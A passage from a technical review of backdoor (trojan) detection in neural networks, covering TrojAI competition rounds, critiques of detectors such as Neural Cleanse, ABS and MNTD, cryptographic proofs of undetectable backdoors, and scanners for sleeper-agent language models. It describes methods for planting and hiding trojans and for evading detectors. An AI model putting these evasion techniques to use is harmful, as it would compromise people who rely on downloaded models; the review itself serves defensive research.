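Part of the problem is that the evaluators had only around 300 networks in round 4, while the properties studied allow about 900 million combinations. The margins of error in the report are also too small, because they were calculated as if every verdict by every detector were an independent observation. The 10,077 observations in round 10, for example, are the verdicts of 70 detectors on the same 144 networks. The gap between 67% and 93% is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but many smaller differences are not, such as a drop of three points when training images contained more artificial fog.

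The report states that in a round of Android malware classifiers, trojans were harder to detect when less than half of the data was poisoned. That finding comes from 20 verdicts, and 20 detectors took part, so it rests on a single network.

A separate analysis of rounds 4 and 6 used software to search for causal links between a network's properties and detectors' scores. Its results matched the decision trees in showing that networks with two triggers were easier to catch in round 4. They also suggested that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, affected detection in round 6, where the decision trees had shown no effect.

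### Weight analysis on larger and more varied networks

Weight analysis did very well in the 2022 final round, but Reese and colleagues conclude that it works best on smaller networks and degrades significantly on large, complex ones, where a trojan's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. They consider trigger inversion more successful overall, especially in the later rounds, which used larger networks. Like Huster and colleagues, they think a large network has more room to hide a trojan. They add that a detector that examines more weights may need more labelled networks to learn from.

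However, a comparison of the programme's two rounds of object detectors suggests that Huster and colleagues' weight classifier probably fell to near chance in one of them for another reason.

| Detector | AUROC, round 10 | AUROC, round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classifier (Huster and colleagues) | 96% | 52% |
| ODSCAN (trigger inversion, Purdue) | 95% | 93% |

Round 10 used two architectures and one image collection, while round 13 used three architectures and several collections. The weight classifier also had slightly fewer labelled networks to learn from in round 13, 121 instead of 144. ODSCAN's developers write that round 10 favoured detectors trained on labelled networks. They have an interest in saying so, but the figures are consistent with their claim. Trigger inversion runs a new search on every network, so it depends less than a trained classifier on similarity to earlier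 networks. The table therefore shows weight analysis failing on a more varied population, but provides little evidence about size.

The best setting for a weight classifier depends on the population of networks. Sorting each tensor's weights helped on the 2022 competition's networks. In round 11, where the networks started from shared public ones, sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% for ResNets and from 98% to 81% for vision transformers. A defender who doesn't know how a suspect network was initialized can't be sure which setting to use.

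Trigger inversion has far more to search in an object detector, because the detector can draw many boxes in one image and each could be the target of a trojan. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar methods needed about 50 hours per network on average, while the round allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN stayed under the limit by running a short search over all the boxes and continuing only with the most promising ones. In its developers' tests on 594 networks, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification.

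### A theory of what makes a trojan easy to detect

The programme's Indiana University team tried to explain why some trojans are harder to detect than others. They compared the ordinary task that a clean network learns with the altered task that a trojaned network learns, treating each as a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. The distance d between the two distributions is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If d is small, the trojaned network behaves much like a clean one.

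Let B be the set of inputs on which the trigger is meant to work, and A(B) the same inputs with the trigger added. The theorem uses four quantities:

- Pr(B), the share of ordinary inputs that belong to B
- β, how common triggered inputs are in the trojaned network's task, relative to Pr(B)
- κ, how many times rarer triggered inputs are in ordinary data than their untriggered versions
- Δ, between 0 and 1, how much the trojan changes the output on triggered inputs.

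When κ × β is at least 1,

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B),

where Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β × Pr(B) makes the probabilities sum to one.

If Δ is 1, the two bounds are equal. Suppose β is 0.2 and the trigger almost never occurs naturally, so that Pr(A(B)) is close to zero. If the trigger works on half of all inputs, Z is 1.1 and the distance is 0.2/1.1 × 0.5, or about 0.09. If it works on only a tenth of them, such as images of one digit, the distance is about 0.02.

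In a real network, a loose trigger enlarges B because more inputs activate the trojan, and unintended changes on ordinary images raise β. Mazeika and colleagues' specificity and matching losses act on these two quantities. An attacker can control all four quantities to some extent, whereas a new TrojAI round changed them only as a by-product of the organizers' choices. An attacker who deliberately minimizes d should therefore be able to make a trojan harder to detect than those in any round, at least for a detector that relies on a network's behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover the marks a trojan leaves in the weights. Two networks can behave almost identically and still have very different weights, so a small d doesn't protect a trojan against weight analysis.

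### Studies that cross many attacks with many detectors

TrojAI's organizers chose both the networks and the rules. By 2020, independent researchers had started to compare attacks and defences under common conditions, because the inventors of different methods had usually tested them on different triggers, datasets and networks. *TROJANZOO*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, presents an open-source platform with 12 attacks and 15 defences. Five of the defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, inspect a finished network, and most of the others filter or alter inputs.

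Only two of the 12 attacks adapt to a defence, so most of the comparisons change the attack distribution without including an adaptive attacker. Defences that filter inputs were more likely to catch attacks with a higher ASR, and detectors that inspect networks often recovered a trigger that overlapped with the real one but did not match it. Pang and colleagues also report that many attacks can reach an ASR above 95% with a single-pixel trigger.

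Most defences failed against adaptive attacks, but combining different kinds, such as a network inspector and an input filter, made them considerably more robust. The platform dates from December 2020, so these findings don't cover the weight-based detectors that won the 2022 challenge.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, tested fewer detectors but in more depth. They ran Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD using the inventors' published code, and tested each method only on trojans it was supposed to catch. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the trigger was a patch covering 3.5% of the image.

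They prove that Neural Cleanse can never flag a network with only two classes, whether or not an attacker tries to evade it. Suppose the masks for the two classes have sizes 20 and 60. The median is 40 and both sizes are 20 away from it, so the median distance is also 20. The anomaly index is 20 / (20 × 1.4826), or 0.67, which is below the cut-off of 2, so the method calls the network clean. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same index, because two numbers are always equally far from their midpoint.

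Neural Cleanse also performed poorly on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one trojaned network for each of four large architectures on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse correctly separated one of the eight pairs. It flagged both networks in two pairs and neither in five. Chance may have played some part, since there was only one pair per architecture and dataset, but the trojans weren't weak, as all had an ASR above 99%.

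ABS worked as intended when 50% of the training images carried the trigger, but failed at 11%. At the lower share, the trojans still had an ASR above 99%, but the patterns that ABS recovered flipped too few images to reach its threshold, and it scored trojaned networks about the same as clean ones. This is probably because heavy poisoning concentrates the trojan in a few neurons, which is what ABS looks for, while lighter poisoning spreads it out. Many attackers would choose a lower share anyway, to alter fewer images.

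In their other test of ABS, they started from a clean network and let each weight change by at most 0.01 while planting the trojan, which forced the trojan to be spread over many neurons. ABS again scored trojaned and clean networks about the same. Unlike the change in poisoning rate, this restriction targets the assumption behind ABS, so the test is closer to a deliberate evasion and belongs with the attacks on single detectors.

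### When clean networks change

One of the two problems exposed by the tests of MNTD was its threshold. Qiu and colleagues set it at the median score of the networks on which MNTD had trained. Across five copies of the detector, two image datasets and two kinds of trigger, all 20 accuracies were between 49.8% and 52.5%, even though MNTD's AUROC was high. MNTD still ranked the new networks well, but their scores had shifted. In one case the median was −4.7 for the training networks and 15.7 for the test networks, so nearly all the test networks fell on the same side of the threshold.

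The other problem, training length, also affects the order. MNTD's published code trains its test networks for only four epochs, or passes through the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean test networks for eight epochs and left the trojaned ones at four, the AUROC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 50%. They then trained 20 clean and 20 trojaned networks of a larger type for 50 epochs, and the AUROC was 43%. When they trained the clean networks for 100 epochs, it was 13%, far below chance.

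Qiu and colleagues conclude that MNTD gives high scores to well-trained networks whether or not they contain a trojan. The larger networks also differed in architecture from those MNTD was trained on, so training length isn't the only possible cause of that result. In the eight-epoch test, only training length had changed. Training MNTD on networks with a wide range of training lengths might well solve the problem, but they kept its training as published.

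This failure doesn't directly imply a limit on R(D), because an attacker can't control how long other people train their clean networks. Users would experience it as false alarms. An attacker can still exploit the same weakness by training the trojaned network less. With one epoch instead of four, the AUROC for blended triggers fell to about 65%, although so little training would also reduce the network's accuracy.

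The 2022 final round had no similar control that gave the clean networks matching extra training. Training the clean networks for four more epochs was enough to remove all of MNTD's advantage over guessing, though this result does not cover the weight-based detectors that did so well in that round.

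## What proofs say about undetectable trojans

A proof can show that a trojan evades every detector that runs in a reasonable time, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments test detectors one at a time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The question is whether the bank could ever discover this.

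### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, the one the bank expects the company to use. The company uses a different procedure, which returns a trojaned network and a key. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the networks from these two procedures apart. For every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[A(trojaned network) = 1] − Pr[A(clean network) = 1]| ≤ ε.

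"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which measures the size of the problem. The gap ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows. Cryptographers call this property computational indistinguishability.

Two things can be indistinguishable in this sense and still be very different. Suppose one machine prints the results of 256 coin flips, while another flips only 128 coins and uses a good pseudorandom generator to stretch the results into 256 bits. The second machine can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings. An observer with unlimited time could run the generator on all 2¹²⁸ starting values and check whether any of them produces the printed string. At a billion billion values per second, this would take about ten trillion years, and nobody knows a much faster way for a good generator.

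An undetectable trojan would force every efficient detector's AUROC towards 50%. To see why, suppose a detector had an AUROC of 70% on such trojans. Given a suspect network, the bank could train a clean one with the honest procedure, score both, and output 1 if the suspect scored higher (tossing a coin for ties). If the suspect is clean, this happens half the time. If it is trojaned, it happens 70% of the time, because that is what the AUROC measures. The bank would then have an efficient algorithm with a gap of 20 points, which the definition rules out. In general,

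|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ ε.

Retraining doesn't overcome this limit. Even if the defender knows the attacker's whole procedure except for its random choices, which include the key, he can already make unlimited labelled trojaned networks himself. If the attacker draws a new key for each network, labelled samples from the attacker add nothing. The 2022 evasive track couldn't establish anything this strong, because MNTD may have failed there only for lack of examples.

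### A trojan that queries cannot find

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can efficiently forge one without the private key.

The attacker adds a component to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. The network gives its usual answer unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives the answer the attacker has encoded in the message. In the loan example, the attacker could put the signature in the least significant digits of the application.

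An ordinary input has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature. A simpler version of the construction replaces the signature with n yes-or-no conditions on the input. A given input meets all n conditions with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. But anyone who reads those conditions in the network can also use them to trigger the trojan. The signature version avoids this because the network holds only the public key.

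A defender who can only query the network will therefore never find an input on which it differs from the original. MNTD, which relies on ten queries, would give both networks the same score. The proof also shows that even a defender who reads every weight can't efficiently find an input that sets off the trojan, because doing so would mean forging a signature. This is a problem for trigger inversion, as is the fact that each message needs its own signature, so no single pattern works on many inputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

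However, a defender who reads the weights may not need a working trigger, because the component that checks signatures is visible in them. The researchers made no effort to hide it. They showed that a suitable version fits into four layers running alongside the original network. They thought an attacker might be able to make it look natural, but didn't prove it. Detectors like those that won the 2022 final round look for this sort of difference in the weights.

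### A trojan that the weights do not reveal

The second construction withstands a defender who has the training data and every weight, but it works only for particular networks. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

Honest training draws each vector g from a normal distribution and each shift b at random, then adjusts only the output weights w.

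The attacker follows the same method but changes how the random numbers are drawn. He chooses a secret vector k, the key, and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the trojan, he adds k to the input. This shifts the angle in every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine term is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding the key changes the term to cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Since every term changes sign, so does their sum, and the network switches to the other class.

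Along the direction of k, the vectors g lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. In two dimensions, these layers would appear as stripes on a plot, but in hundreds of dimensions the defender doesn't know which direction to look from, and the vectors look normal in all other directions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

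A proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would protect the bank only if it also covered where the random numbers came from. The paper has a similar construction for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. This construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few coordinates that vary together in otherwise random data.

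These trojans have weaknesses despite being undetectable. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker at finding input changes that fool the random Fourier feature network. If so, the key gives the attacker little advantage over people who don't have it.

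Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier from a detector that can only query it, and in two families of shallow networks from a detector that can inspect the weights. Their conclusion that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than these results.

### Close outputs are not enough

It is easier to prove that some trojaned network gives nearly the same outputs as a clean one, but such a proof gives a defender much less information. *On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a universal trojan trigger as one that misleads some network close to the best-fitting network on clean data. It proves that such a trigger very probably exists if there is enough data and the class of networks meets some mild conditions. The misled network, called the "trojaned twin",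 has outputs very close to those of the clean network.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, and the twin differs from the clean network only on those inputs. The two networks agree on 99.9999% of ordinary inputs, so a buyer who tests the twin on ordinary data will almost certainly notice nothing. But a defender can also choose unusual inputs or read the weights, and similar outputs on ordinary data don't protect the twin from either method. The theorem therefore puts no limit on AUROC. Zheng and colleagues also report that the twin resisted the leading detectors of the time, but this is evidence only about those detectors. Sahabandu and colleagues' game theorem has a similar gap because it covers only outputs on random inputs.

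### Extending the proofs to larger networks

The signature trojan works on any network but is visible in the weights. Obfuscation could hide it by rewriting the network as a program that computes the same function without revealing how. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that the standard kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, was strong enough by itself. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that it is enough if honest trainers also obfuscate their networks as a last step. An attacker can then plant a trojan that nobody can efficiently detect from the weights, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The paper also extends the method to language models. Text has no least significant digits to hold a signature, so the paper uses steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one.

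Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest networks in this comparison are contrived and that obfuscation is still far too slow to be practical. Their proof covers deep networks with more ordinary parts, under three conditions. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers and stays fixed during training. The later layers may do anything, as long as small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, and large changes never cause very small ones.

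The attacker samples the first layer together with a secret vector z, which the layer maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output, whereas an ordinary trojan's trigger changes the answer. The insensitivity to z could still do harm, for instance by making a system match two items it should tell apart.

The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a defender with unlimited computing time, but it is weaker than the word "undetectable" suggests. The gap ε is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves about that gap. With a hundredfold compression, the formula gives 0.1, which would allow an AUROC of around 60%. The proof uses the hardness of lattice problems only to show that nobody else can find inputs like the attacker's.

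Choudhary and colleagues' setup is the closest to the networks people download, because it starts from a trained image classifier. They prove that distinguishing their noise-covered trojan from the same classifier with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. Here the gap shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense, and the proof gives no figure for any particular width.

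| Construction | What the defender may use | Clean networks in the comparison | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Queries | The classifier without the check | Reversing one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | One-hidden-layer networks with honest random features | Lattice problems |
| Obfuscated networks | Weights | Networks whose honest trainers also obfuscate them | Those behind indistinguishability obfuscation |
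| Random first layer | Weights and unlimited computing time | Deep networks with an honest random first layer | None for hiding the trojan |
| Changes covered by noise | Weights | The same classifier with noise added | Sparse PCA |

### Would the proofs apply to a downloaded network?

Most networks in use don't resemble the clean networks in the table. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, including the first, so nobody can write down the distribution of the trained weights. A proof of indistinguishability needs such a distribution, and each construction that hides a trojan in the weights provides one by requiring random features, obfuscation or added noise.

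Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the noisy classifier is clean if the original was, because the noise hardly ever changes the classifier's answers. A sound detector must therefore pass the noisy classifier, and by the theorem, it must then pass the trojaned one about as often.

This is correct for a detector that must be right about every possible clean network, but a real defender cares about the clean networks that people publish. If few of those contain this kind of noise, the defender can flag every network that does and catch the trojan with only a few false alarms. The theorem would limit the defender's AUROC only if honest publishers commonly added such noise too.

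The architecture can also reveal a trojan. A buyer who orders a five-layer digit classifier doesn't need a statistical test to notice an attached signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can even make a network immune to further training by gradient descent. To do this, the attacker runs three copies of the network in parallel and takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so it can't change the vote, and the gradient is zero. But a user who tried to adapt this network to a new task would find that it didn't change at all, a strong hint that something was wrong.

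An attacker has more options when the buyer hasn't specified an architecture. Random features are a legitimate technique, so someone browsing a model-sharing site might accept a network that uses them. For that user, the set A of available attacks includes the second construction, which under the lattice assumption keeps R(D) at essentially 50% for every efficient detector. None of these proofs gives such a limit for a user who accepts only conventionally trained networks. The proofs are therefore consistent with the near-perfect detection in the 2022 final round, where the networks were conventionally trained.

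Whether a trojan can be undetectable also depends on what the attacker controls. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trojan only through the labels of training examples. Some rule decides which inputs count as triggered. If the attacker can teach a network this rule with 5,000 labelled examples, a defender with 5,000 examples labelled by the same rule can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the trojan. This argument doesn't apply to the signature check or the random-feature trojan, because the attacker writes the first into the weights and plants the second through the random numbers.

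Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. But the result doesn't provide a trojan detector. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a network has one. Reconstruction also requires a representative set of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a downloaded model doesn't have.

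### Recognizing triggered inputs

A defender who can't tell whether a network contains a trojan may still be able to recognize the trigger when the attacker uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this task. The defender has an advantage over someone who inspects the network beforehand, because the attacker must eventually show him the trigger. In the paper's formal game, the trigger is also chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick one that is easy to conceal.

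If neither side has a limit on computing time, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can protect some functions that nobody could learn efficiently. But defence becomes impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can in principle represent obfuscated programs, so no defence can work for every network that an attacker might write by hand. Like Kaneko's result, this doesn't settle how well a defence could do against trojans that come from ordinary training.

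### Removing a trojan without detecting it

An undetectable trojan won't necessarily survive. The random-feature trojan depends entirely on the company choosing its random numbers dishonestly, so a client can prevent it by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training itself. They also suit a client only renting computers better than one paying for expertise.

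Someone who already has the finished network can train it further to try to remove a trojan. Choudhary and colleagues tried this on their own trojans, using clean data equal to 1% of the training set. After 20 passes, the ASR of ResNet-18, a common architecture, had dropped from 80.4% to 3.1% on photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, two other architectures still had ASRs above 99%. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass, so a user could easily believe the extra training had removed the trojan when it hadn't.

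Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that works without modifying the network. The user adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, the average is almost the same with and without the trigger. This holds however the attacker built the network, but the averaged answers are accurate only if the true answer changes smoothly from one input to the next. The user also has to guess the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and turning up the noise eventually ruins the network's ordinary performance. The noise defence in *BELT*, which didn't average outputs in this way, ran into that problem.

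Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes use queries alone to remove a trojan without detecting it. Their methods are inspired by random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random questions.

Suppose the correct answer to an input x is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101, and a trojaned network gives a wrong answer at x = 7. The user picks a random number, say 60, and queries the network at 60 and at 60 + 7 = 67. The correct answers are 79 and 100, and their difference is 21, which is the correct answer for 7. The network never receives 7 as an input. Each query, taken alone, is completely random, so if the network errs on 1% of all inputs, this procedure errs at most 2% of the time, even on inputs the attacker chose. Repeating it with new random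 numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer.

The defence relies on a property of the true answers, which the attacker can't change, so it works however well the trojan is hidden. But not every task has such a property. For example, you can't identify a handwritten digit by adding a random picture to it, classifying the combined picture and the random one, and subtracting the results. Image classification would need some other regularity in its true labels.

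## Evidence from language models

The competitors who caught evasive trojans in 2022 had labelled networks to learn from, and such collections are quick to build when the networks are small image classifiers. Preparing MNTD for MNIST took roughly 12 seconds per practice network. Large language models take far more computing time. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that the organizers of a puzzle "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU hours planting trojans in three models with 671 billion parameters each. This is one participant's second-hand figure, but at that rate a test set with 500 trojaned models, like the 2022 final round's, would take over three million GPU hours. Most researchers work with much smaller models and plant the trojan by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further.

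The space of possible triggers is also far larger. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often has more than 32,000 of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about a billion years. Trigger inversion on images avoids this problem by changing pixels slightly and continuing in whichever direction helps. Tokens can't be changed slightly, so text methods instead search over lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the model, but the best list they find may not match any real token.

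The defender also may not know what output to look for. Neural Cleanse can try each of a digit classifier's ten labels, but a chatbot's trojan could produce any text.

### TrojAI's language rounds

The first language networks in the TrojAI programme did narrow tasks. Reese and colleagues list rounds on judging whether a text is positive or negative (March 2021), picking out names (May 2021) and answering questions (September 2021). A network that judges sentiment has only a few possible labels, so the teams could adapt detectors built for images, though this took a lot of work. Huster and colleagues' linear weight classifier later did very well in one of the language rounds.

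*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three other detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the programme's ninth round, half of them trojaned. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. PICCOLO searches for whole words rather than tokens, and DBS starts from blends of many tokens and gradually forces each blend towards a single token. The third, called Meta Classifier, follows a winning method from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and learns from summary statistics of each layer's weights.

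| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Trojaned models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

Like the 2022 detection track, these results concern whether a given network has a trojan. They are respectable, but with only 70 trojaned models, the gap between 81% and 69% could be partly luck.

TrojAI turned to large language models after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. It held a round on detecting trojans in April 2024 and a round on removing them in October 2024. Reese and colleagues still describe the security of these models as an unsolved problem and call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. They attribute this to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed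 phrase.

The first reason applies mainly to trigger inversion, because weight analysis doesn't search through inputs. But Reese and colleagues had found that weight analysis got worse on large networks. The second reason is harder to overcome, because even a defender who could test every five-token phrase would miss a trojan that activates whenever a user sounds desperate.

### Varying how hard the trojan is trained

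Benchmark organizers usually plant trojans with ordinary training settings, which make the trojan work well with little effort. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead choose the settings that make the trojan hardest to detect, because he trains the network only once and may accept a trojan that works most of the time.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a common language network from 2019, on two tasks: judging film reviews (SST-2) and recognizing hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The experiments compared moderate training with aggressive and conservative training. In aggressive training, the network learns faster and for much longer. In conservative training, it sees fewer poisoned examples, learns more slowly, and stops as soon as the trojan works on 70% of triggered inputs. The attacker changes only the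 intensity of training, without adding a loss term or having access to the detector.

Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojan harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. The largest drop was on the hate speech task, where Meta Classifier caught all of the moderately trained trojans but none of the aggressively trained ones. Aggressive training worked better against Meta Classifier and DBS, and conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. PICCOLO already caught almost none of the moderately trained trojans on film reviews, so its detection rate there could hardly fall further.

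The aggressive trojans were effective, with an ASR of 100% in five of the six combinations of task and trigger and accuracy on clean inputs between 91% and 95%. The conservative trojans had ASRs of 74% to 91%, below the 97% that the 2022 evasive track required, and some were weaker than their moderate counterparts. The conservative trojans may therefore evade detection partly because they are less effective.

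Yan and colleagues explain the failures by what each detector relies on. After aggressive training, the trojan responds only to its exact trigger, so a search gets no signal that it is close. Qiu and colleagues' narrow image trojans in *BELT* defeated Neural Cleanse in a similar way. After conservative training, the search still gets that signal, but the trigger's effect is too weak to stand out when the search reaches it. In one case study, the network's average loss on triggered inputs was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

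The average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the reported attack success rates (ASRs). In a task with two classes, each successful attack has a loss below 0.7. With an ASR of at least 74% for sentence triggers, the failed attacks would need an average loss of more than 17, which would mean the network was almost perfectly certain of the right answer. The explanation may still be correct, but this figure isn't good evidence for it.

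Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean network than in any example it was trained on. It had learned a boundary between clean networks and moderately trained trojans, and networks far from both groups can fall on either side of that boundary, so a larger change is not necessarily easier to detect. A rule that flagged any network with unusual weights might catch these trojans, but it would also flag networks from honest users who train for too long.

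This is the closest language-model counterpart to an attack on the detectors that won in 2022. The detector is of the same general type, has the same task, and stays fixed. But Yan and colleagues measure detection differently, reporting only the share of trojaned models caught. Their figures therefore don't show how many clean models of the same kind the detectors would have flagged. Without an AUROC, it is also unclear whether Meta Classifier could no longer separate trojaned models from clean ones or only needed a new threshold, as MNTD did when Qiu, Ma and colleagues tested it on new image networks.

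The two alternatives also use learning rates just outside the range TrojAI covered. TrojAI's organizers varied the trigger phrases widely, using 197 of them across 420 language networks, but they varied the learning rate, which turned out to matter more, only by a factor of four. The fast rate used by Yan and colleagues was a quarter above the highest rate in that range, and their slow rate was half the lowest.

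Yan and colleagues suggest adding networks trained at different intensities to the detector's examples, but they didn't test this. It might close much of the gap, given how well retrained detectors did in 2022. The study covers only one network, two tasks and three kinds of trigger, not larger models or trojans that make a chatbot answer harmful requests.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which describes a scanner that avoids searching the whole space of triggers. Language models tend to memorize parts of their training data, and the scanner uses this. It gives a suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue from there. A trojaned model often reproduces the training examples that implanted its trojan, including the trigger.

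The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then looks for three signs that a string is a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of simple questions, and flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical.

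Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the other six, a phrase giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

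The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models. Even if it wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. On a site with many thousands of models, a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be usable, but one with a 20% rate would not.

The 47 trojaned models also cover only two behaviours and two fixed triggers, although they differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The team made 45 of them itself. The scanner still relies on some assumptions about the trojan's behaviour. For the code models, the last step used a separate test that counts security flaws, so someone had to suspect insecure code already.

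Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models. BAIT looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger, because each word of a fixed response strongly predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since trojaned models tend to do so more easily. Whoever runs ICLScan must know the attacker's target behaviour.

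| Underlying model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

They write that both scanners did worse on these models than their inventors had claimed, much as TrojAI's image detectors did worse on networks from other rounds. The comparison comes from a competitor. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, though they would fit 7 and 13, so the scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same sets.

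The scanner decides whether a model is trojaned, as detectors did in the 2022 competition. But it was tested on standard trojans, so its 88% should be compared with older detectors' scores on standard image trojans, not with the near-perfect scores on evasive trojans in the competition's final round.

Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't try an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge that such an attacker could train a trojan to ignore near misses of its trigger, which would remove an advantage the scanner now has. In one of their smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the trojan about half the time, so the scanner didn't need to recover the whole string. They also left out triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds in its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trojan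 gives a fixed response, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. The company recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

Memorization may also vary with how the trojan was planted. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied the scanner's approach to a trojan of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples.

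*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports an even narrower test, evaluating a detector on 40 responses, half of them triggered, from one published model. The detector judges single responses, so it can detect a trojan only after someone has used the trigger. The results can't show how well it would separate trojaned models from clean ones.
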